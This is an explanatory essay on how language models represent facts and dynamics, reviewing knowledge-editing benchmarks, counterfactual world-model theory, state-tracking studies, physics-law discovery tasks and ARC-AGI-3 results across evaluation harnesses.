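*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that measures whether the consequences of editing a fact follow. Its edits use recent facts, random facts and facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, a public database. Each edit comes with questions about related facts that should change and others that shouldn't.

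They counted only successful edits, and only questions whose underlying facts the model already knew. Before asking about a person's new siblings, for example, they checked that the model could name the new mother's children. Ignorance of the surrounding facts therefore can't explain the failures. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three editing methods on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In the examples, the edit gives the musician Prince a new brother.

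| What the question tests | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that follows by a logical rule | Who is the new brother's sibling? | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| A fact about the new brother | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| A fact reached through another subject | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
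| A fact that should stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

In the last row, more than 60 per cent of the answers that should have stayed the same became wrong. The edits therefore damaged unrelated facts as well as failing to change what they should have changed. The models did much better when a question merely used another name for the same subject, answering at least 86.8 per cent correctly in every setting.

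Edits to well-known subjects produced fewer of the right consequences. After the editing method ROME changed facts about random subjects in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the model got 53.8 per cent of the facts that followed from the edits by a logical rule correct, but only 5.5 per cent after edits to popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on them. We would expect this if the model stores those facts separately, since editing one leaves the others unchanged.

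Later methods haven't removed the problem. *SUIT* (2025) tested three methods, including two newer than those in the original study, on 100 popular subjects from RippleEdits. The newer two always transferred the edit to other names for the subject, but scored only 21 and 26 per cent on facts that followed by a logical rule. All three scored zero on facts reached through another subject. That looks odd, because MEMIT, one of the three, scored 21 per cent on the same kind of question with GPT-2 XL in the original study.

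Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and Hamada M. (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, extracted logical rules from a database and used them to generate multi-step questions. Scores on the edited facts were up to 24 per cent higher than scores on the facts that followed from them. Some researchers now try to make edits spread to their consequences. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to extend each edit to related facts, and *PropMEND* (2025) trains an additional network to spread the edits. An improvement from such methods would show that an edit can reach related facts with help, but not that the model connects those facts by itself.

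Most of the consequences in these benchmarks also follow by definition. For example, two people with the same mother are siblings because of what "sibling" means, not because of any process in the world. RippleEdits therefore mainly tests whether a model's facts are consistent with each other, as they would be in a static map. A model could answer every question correctly without knowing how anything changes over time.

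### Telling the model instead

A model may score badly after an edit either because it stores facts as unconnected entries, or because the editing method put the new fact where the model can't connect it to the others. Cohen and colleagues provide a way to distinguish these explanations. They left the model's parameters unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact.

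The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two approaches on LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, and for GPT-3, which could be tested only with prompts.

| | Facts that follow by a rule, random subjects | Facts that follow by a rule, popular subjects | Facts that should stay the same, random subjects | Facts that should stay the same, popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, edited with ROME | 54.3 | 22.0 | 38.9 | 20.6 |
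| LLaMA, told in the prompt | 71.1 | 57.2 | 69.6 | 78.0 |
| GPT-3, told in the prompt | 69.0 | 31.0 | 100 | 83.8 |

LLaMA has the same knowledge in both rows apart from the edit, so it could infer many consequences that the edit didn't produce. The failures after editing are therefore evidence about how the model stores facts, and much weaker evidence about what it can infer from them. Park's small networks had a similar problem when they learned about the cities of Atlantis only from distances.

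The prompt method has an unfair advantage on some other questions in the benchmark because, as *PropMEND* points out, a model can answer them by copying from the edited fact. If the prompt names Prince's new brother, the model only has to repeat the name when asked for the sibling of the founder of Prince's record company. The table therefore includes only facts that follow by a rule and facts that should stay the same, where copying generally helps less.

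GPT-3's low score on popular subjects has a different cause. It declined to answer 49 per cent of a sample of 100 questions about facts that follow by a rule, compared with 28 per cent for LLaMA. The benchmark counts this as failure, but "unknown" is sometimes a sensible reply. Cohen and colleagues list the language spoken in Rome among the facts that should change if Rome were in France, but France could instead contain a large city where people speak Italian. Goodman's examples of coins and copper suggest that a supposition has definite consequences only when something determines which other truths to keep. Nothing determines this for Rome being in France in the way that the laws of physics do for a heavier Sun.

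### Rotated directions and other number systems

Prompts can also change a whole system of relations instead of one fact. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2021) gave language models small grids written as text, with examples of what direction words such as "left" and "north" meant on them. They tested whether the models could apply related words that were not in the examples.

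To find out whether the models relied on the usual meanings of the words, the researchers rotated the world. If "north" points right and "east" points down, then "south" must point left and "west" up. They also assigned directions to words at random, so that the relations between the words no longer held. The largest model, a version of GPT-3, coped with rotated worlds but did much worse with random ones. This suggests that it used the relations between the directions and didn't just copy the examples. However, a rotated set of directions is still static, and the test involved no rule for how anything on the grid changes.

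*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on ordinary tasks and on versions that kept the procedure but changed an assumption. In one, the model had to add numbers in base nine, where 45 + 36 is 82 instead of 81. In another, it had to place objects in a room with the compass directions changed. Separate questions checked whether the model had understood the changed assumption, so that a misread prompt wouldn't count as a failure of reasoning.

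GPT-4 and the other models tested usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the familiar ones. Newer models are far more capable, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about them. The design is still useful because an addition procedure can have base ten built into it, just as Kepler's third law has the Sun's mass built into it. Such a procedure always gives the right sum until the base changes. A model that adds as accurately in base nine as in base ten has a rule with the base as a variable, unless its training text contained enough base-nine sums for it to learn them separately.

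### Equal predictions, different counterfactuals

All these tests change something and observe the result. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what actually happened can get counterfactuals wrong however accurate it is, so measuring its accuracy can't replace these tests.

Its main example is a captain who chooses a heading while an unseen current pushes the boat off course. The captain later wants to know where the boat would have ended up on a different heading in the same current. No record contains the answer, because each voyage has only one heading. A world model trained on many voyages can learn the range of outcomes for each heading, but not which outcomes on different headings would result from the same current.

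A simple case shows why more data can't help. Let U be a hidden disturbance that is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. Suppose action a always gives the outcome U, while action b follows one of two rules:

Y(a) = U, and either Y(b) = U or Y(b) = 1 − U

Under both rules, the outcomes of b are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two worlds produce the same data. But if someone takes action a and observes 0.9, action b would also have given 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other. A model could predict the distribution of outcomes perfectly in both worlds without containing any information about which value b would have given.

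*Counterfactual World Models* shows that representing the hidden disturbance explicitly does not solve the problem either. The model could infer the disturbance from the observed outcome and use the same disturbance to calculate the result of the other action, but the labels for the disturbance are arbitrary. If we relabel every disturbance U as 1 − U for action b only, all the model's predictions stay the same, but its counterfactual answer changes from 0.9 to 0.1.

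This result matters for the wider dispute because some definitions of a world model require it to predict the effects of changes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, for example, holds that a useful world model must predict how its environment changes under intervention, not only which observations occur together. Successful prediction can't by itself establish the stronger kind of counterfactual knowledge, which is knowing what would have happened in a particular event if something had been different.

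### Assumptions that recover the answer

Counterfactuals can be recovered with additional information about how outcomes under different actions belong together. *Counterfactual World Models* lists several sources:

- **Paired outcomes or a known mechanism.** A simulator can replay the same current with a different heading.
- **An additive disturbance.** The current shifts the boat by the same amount whatever its heading.
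- **Preserved rank.** If a stronger disturbance always gives a larger outcome under every action, an event in the top tenth under one action stays in the top tenth under the others.
- **Smooth physical forces over a short time.** The action and the disturbance act as separate forces, so neither has had time to alter the other's effect very much.

If one of the last three assumptions holds, ordinary data are enough to find or approximate the answer, provided the data cover the relevant actions and no hidden factor influenced which action was taken. But the same data can never confirm that the disturbance is additive or that ranks stay the same, so those assumptions have to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of the physics.

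For smooth forces, the paper uses a very simple correction. If μ is the model's average prediction and z is the observed outcome after action a, the estimate for action b is

z + μ(b) − μ(a)

Suppose the model predicts that a boat will end up 100 metres east if it heads east and 100 metres north if it heads north. The boat heads east and ends up 110 metres east and 15 metres south of where it started, so the current has moved it 10 metres east and 15 metres south. If it had headed north in the same current, it would have ended up about 10 metres east and 85 metres north.

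The share of the disturbance that this estimate misses shrinks with the square of the time step, so halving a short step reduces that share to roughly a quarter of its previous size. In four simulated environments, the correction raised the variance explained in the true counterfactual outcomes from 38–46 per cent to 86–96 per cent, without retraining.

The correction can make predictions worse when its assumption is wrong. In the world where action b gives 1 − U, the correction's average squared error is four times that of ignoring the observed outcome and always guessing 0.5. The correction can also fail when objects collide, or when the disturbance changes the strength of the action, as a worn motor does.

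The proof concerns models of actions and their outcomes, so it doesn't apply directly to language models. Their training text also contains statements of laws and people's answers to "what if" questions, which could supply some of the missing information. But a model may not have combined these into a usable rule.

The proof also does not cover deterministic systems, where no hidden disturbance varies. The simulated planets of Vafa and colleagues are one such system. If a planet's star were twice as heavy, the planet would move as any planet with the same position and velocity does around a star of that mass. The stars in their data have different masses, so a network could learn the answer for masses within that range.

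But no amount of such data would show what happens with an exponent of 2.1, because every recorded orbit fits an exponent of 2. To work that out, a system needs a formula with a separate exponent that it can change before recalculating the orbit. A network that continues ellipses could match every recorded orbit without such a formula.

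## Dynamics in language models trained on text

A language model trained on physics textbooks has an advantage over a network trained only on orbits, because it can write out Newton's law of gravitation, replace the exponent 2 with 2.1 and start calculating. But reciting a law is easier than applying it to a particular case, and both are different from inferring a law that no textbook contains, so a model may have one of these abilities without the others.

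### Following a shuffle

Applying a law of motion means updating a state again and again. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied a very simple case, in which a model reads a list of rearrangements and has to give the resulting order of some objects. Take three objects in the order ABC and four instructions:

1. Swap the first and second objects. The order is now BAC.
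2. Swap the second and third. The order is now BCA.
3. Swap the first and third. The order is now ACB.
4. Move every object one place to the right, with the last going to the front. The order is now BAC.

Pythia-160M, the language model in most of the experiments, has 12 layers, and the training sequences had 100 instructions. The obvious method, going through the instructions one at a time, would therefore need far more layers than the model has if each instruction used one layer.

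A faster method combines instructions before applying them. Instructions 1 and 2 together move the first object to the end, and instructions 3 and 4 together swap the last two objects. Applying these two combined instructions to ABC gives BCA and then BAC, the same result as before. Each round doubles the number of original instructions that a combined instruction covers, so seven rounds are enough for 128.

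Counting swaps is easier still, but it gives only part of the answer. Instructions 1, 2 and 3 are one swap each and instruction 4 amounts to two, for a total of five. Five is odd, so the final order must be BAC, ACB or CBA. The count doesn't depend on the order of the instructions, so a transformer can compute it in a few early layers.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 900,000 sequences involving either three or five objects, then examined the activations with linear probes and interventions. Some models apparently combined instructions in pairs, then pairs of pairs. Others first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, then found the rest of the answer by combining instructions in a similar way. The accuracy of probes for the current order rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as it should if each layer doubles the number of instructions combined.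 The researchers found no sign that any model processed the instructions one at a time. They caution that a model using either method must show these patterns, but that the patterns don't prove it uses exactly that method.

This is much better evidence of dynamics than a map of cities is. If a network combines instructions 3 and 4 before it has worked out where the objects are, it represents a change separately from any state that undergoes it. A researcher who probed the early layers only for the objects' current order would miss this computation.

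However, the models were almost perfect only on sequences up to about the length of those in training. Their accuracy fell steeply on longer ones, although the rule for combining rearrangements works at any length. Models that only combined rearrangements generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than models that counted swaps first.

Li and colleagues also trained the models specifically for this task, so the result shows that a text-trained model can learn these methods but not that it had already learned them from text. Pythia models pretrained on text tended to use the combining method, while those without pretraining tended to count swaps first. Many other kinds of state tracking reduce mathematically to rearranging five objects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether language models use these methods to follow events in a story.

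### Changes that happen by themselves

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) separately tested changes that an action makes directly and changes that then follow without further action. A shuffle involves only the first kind, because nothing moves unless an instruction moves it. An example of the second kind is water filling a cup in the sink after someone turns on the tap.

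They used 31 text games about everyday and scientific situations. OpenAI's GPT-4 received a list of all the objects in a game with their properties, then predicted either the direct effect of an action or what the environment would do next. The table shows its average accuracy, in per cent, for cases where something changed and GPT-4 wrote out the whole new state.

| Rules supplied in the prompt | Changes caused by the action | Changes the environment makes by itself |
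|---|---|---|
| Written by one of the game's authors | 77.1 | 38.6 |
| Written by a language model that had seen the game's code | 76.1 | 44.1 |
| None | 70.8 | 24.4 |

GPT-4's best score for environmental changes, 49.7 per cent, came when it listed only what had changed.

Removing the rules from the prompt made little difference to how well GPT-4 predicted the effects of actions, so it evidently already knew a good deal about what happens when someone opens or switches on an object. It depended much more on the rules to predict environmental changes. Even with the rules in the prompt, it got most of these changes wrong because it failed to apply what it had been told. Many errors involved properties such as temperature, which the model has to calculate.

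When GPT-4 predicted both kinds of change in one step, it was right in at most 59.9 per cent of the cases where something changed. If errors are independent, fewer than 1 per cent of simulations would still be correct after ten such steps. Four of the researchers scored 80 per cent in a small comparison on five difficult games, using a sample chosen so that GPT-4 would be right about half the time.

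GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, so its scores are out of date, but the distinction between the two kinds of change is still useful. *RLVR-World* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train language models as simulators, tested several models on the same games. All of them did significantly better when the state stayed the same. A model can get those cases right by copying its input, so an average over all cases can overstate how well it simulates the games.

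### Rules inferred from a series of numbers

GPT-4 had words such as "tap" and "cup" to help it. A bare series of numbers gives a model fewer reminders of what it has read. *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (2024) gave language models such series without training them on the task, and examined the probabilities they assigned to the next value. One of the systems was the logistic map:

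x(t + 1) = 3.9 × x(t) × (1 − x(t))

Starting from 0.4, the next values are 0.936, 0.234, 0.698 and 0.822. The series is chaotic, so it never settles into a cycle that a model could copy. The paper reports that predictions improved with the length of the series, roughly as a power law, and concludes that language models can accurately recover the transition rule from a long enough series.

"Rule" may be too strong a word here, because a lookup table built from the prompt could also do well. Among 1,000 earlier values, there will usually be one within about 0.001 of the current value, and the number that followed it will be within about 0.004 of the right answer. Close matches become more common as the series grows, so we would expect a table to improve gradually. Someone who knew the form of the equation could calculate its constant from the first two values, since 0.936 ÷ (0.4 × 0.6) = 3.9,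 but a learner unsure which equation applied would also improve gradually. A prompt that left out part of the range would distinguish this learner from a table, because the table would have no nearby entry to copy there.

Another approach is to look inside the model while it continues a series. *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025) did this with Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba, using the motion of masses connected by springs. The paper used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into components, then measured how closely these correlated with physical quantities, including the Lagrangian, which is the energy of motion minus the energy stored in the springs.

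A strong correlation of this kind can have a simple cause. For a single mass on a frictionless spring, let x be the distance from the resting point, k the stiffness of the spring and E the total energy. The Lagrangian is then

L = ½mv² − ½kx² = E − kx²

Because E stays constant during the motion, L depends only on x. A component that tracked only the distance from the resting point would correlate with the Lagrangian at about 0.975 in absolute value, even if the network had no information about speed or mass. The risk of a misleading match grows when researchers search thousands of components and report the strongest matches. Bao found such a match even in an untrained network, which is a reason to ask for an intervention before concluding that a model uses energy to predict motion.

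### From reciting to applying

Vafa and colleagues tested three general-purpose language models on orbital data. Models like these can easily state Newton's law of gravitation, but most of the three models' force predictions were poor.

To apply the law, a model has to recognise that it is relevant, calculate distances from coordinates, deal with any unknown constants and do the arithmetic correctly for each case. For example, if a planet feels a force of 8 units at 1 AU, the force on it at 2 AU must be 2 units, whatever the masses and the gravitational constant are. A mistake at any step gives a bad answer, so the trial doesn't show which step the models failed at. The trial was also small and dates from 2025, but it does show that a model that can state the correct formula won't necessarily use it when the data require it.

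Good predictions would also have been ambiguous, because a model could make them by recognising gravity and recalling the formula, without inferring anything from the orbits.

### Laws that no textbook contains

Altering the law removes this ambiguity, much as tests using addition in base nine distinguish a general procedure from a memorised one. Tianshi Zheng and colleagues built the benchmark NewtonBench on this principle. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), it contains 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics and systematically changes well-known laws while keeping their units consistent. A model chooses input values, receives the output of the hidden law and has to find the equation. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) reports that the number of queries is limited.

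Suppose the hidden law of gravitation were

F = K m₁m₂ / r^1.5

Doubling the distance would then reduce the force to about 35 per cent of its original value. A model that applied Newton's law from memory would wrongly predict 25 per cent. One that treated the exponent as unknown could calculate it from two queries, because 2^(−1.5) ≈ 0.35. Some tasks are harder because the hidden law is part of a larger system with other equations, so the model has to infer the law from the behaviour of the whole system.

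*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) scores the answers in two ways. Another language model judges whether the proposed equation has the same form as the hidden one, ignoring the values of constants, and a second measure compares the two equations' predictions for 5,000 inputs. Both scores are necessary because an equation can predict well despite having the wrong form, as the chain of straight lines fitted to falling bodies would within its range, or have the right form but predict badly because a constant is far off.

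Memory can still help a model a lot on NewtonBench, because the model has already learned which quantities matter and can start from the familiar law and look for the part that has changed. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) makes this criticism of recent interactive physics benchmarks in general, arguing that they leave the conceptual part of discovery largely untested. It uses simulated worlds with unusual force laws. A model places test particles in these worlds, takes noisy measurements of their paths and revises its hypothesis, which is then tested on how well it predicts the paths of new particles.

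*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) adds a useful control. The first of its 15 basic scenes is an ordinary room with three balls and a grey tile that does not affect their motion. Each of the other scenes changes one physical law. A model that reported a changed law in every scene would therefore be wrong about the ordinary room.

*Model Discovery Agent* comes closest to Woodward's standard for an explanatory relationship. It scores forecasts of what will happen under interventions the model hasn't seen, instead of requiring the right equation.

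### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 gives models even less help. A model plays a series of unfamiliar turn-based games and has to discover from its own moves what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. The score measures how many actions the model needs compared with people, not the share of games it wins. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent.

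When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark appeared in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any leading model, at 0.50 per cent (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent in the standard test and 99.9 per cent in another version, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

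The two versions use the same games but different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and a game. With the Standard harness, all that carries over from one request to the next is the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer to preserve the model's hidden reasoning as well, and to condense long conversations.

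Newer models have raised both scores. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a secondary source, gives these figures, apart from the September results and the adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2:

| Model | Month of result (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
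| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The remaining score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. The scores there for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra match the adapter figures, so Claude Fable 5.2's is probably an adapter figure too.

The harness can't change what a model learned in training, so the gap between the columns must come from how the model uses and keeps information during a game. GPT-6 Astra on its low reasoning setting scored 17.5 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.0 per cent with the adapter. It could evidently work out the rules, or something close to them, in both conditions, but often failed to keep what it needed in its notes. The Standard score therefore reflects note-taking as well as the ability to infer rules.

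Whether the adapter gives models unfair help depends on what it contains, since a harness can include a strategy that a person worked out. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which people had built the harness and zero on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, excludes harnesses that contain knowledge of it. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that are available to every user and were not developed for these games. By that standard, the adapter scores are legitimate evidence of rule-learning, though less suitable for comparing developers.

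Astra's behaviour also looks more like rule use than trial and error. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. Under the Standard harness, it kept notes in its own compact notation on where objects were, what each control did and the order of its planned moves. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict how patrols would move, and it checked its predictions against the game. The patrols move without any action by the player, which is the kind of change that GPT-4 handled worst in the text games.

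### How unfamiliar the games are

A model may also do well because its developers trained it on similar games. Before Astra's release, Guanghan Ning tested this possibility with Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a puzzle combined rules in a less familiar way.

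Stating a rule before seeing any evidence for it is closer to recall than to inference. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't identify the training data. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out broader improvements in reasoning. Both may be right, since familiarity with many games could give a model useful guesses, but it would still need evidence to determine which was correct.

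The games are also much simpler than the physical world. ARC Prize thinks Astra met the benchmark's demand for building causal world models efficiently, but notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. Learning the rules of a new game shows that a model can acquire dynamics from interaction, not that it had already acquired the dynamics of our world from text.

### Where the rule is

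These scores don't show how a model represents the rules it uses. Astra might represent the patrols' movements in its activations and calculate the next position directly, or it might read a rule from its notes at every turn and follow it step by step. It might also have many heuristics for different kinds of moving obstacle that together cover the patrols in these mazes.

When a language model writes a program to simulate a world, at least part of its world model can be inspected. Wang and colleagues distinguish language models that simulate a world directly from those that write code to simulate it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that takes the second approach. Tycho maintains an executable world model and tests it against attempts to prove it wrong. Its developers report a score of 100 per cent on the public games. Anyone can read such a program,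 change the speed of a patrol and run it again, so it counts as a simulator on Andreas's scale. But once the rule is written into the program, the language model's activations need not contain it.

Researchers could test whether Astra's notes guide its play by changing one line, for example to swap the effects of two controls, and checking whether its next moves follow the altered rule. If they don't, the original rule could still be in the hidden reasoning or the activations, and finding it would take the kind of intervention that showed Othello-GPT uses its board representation.
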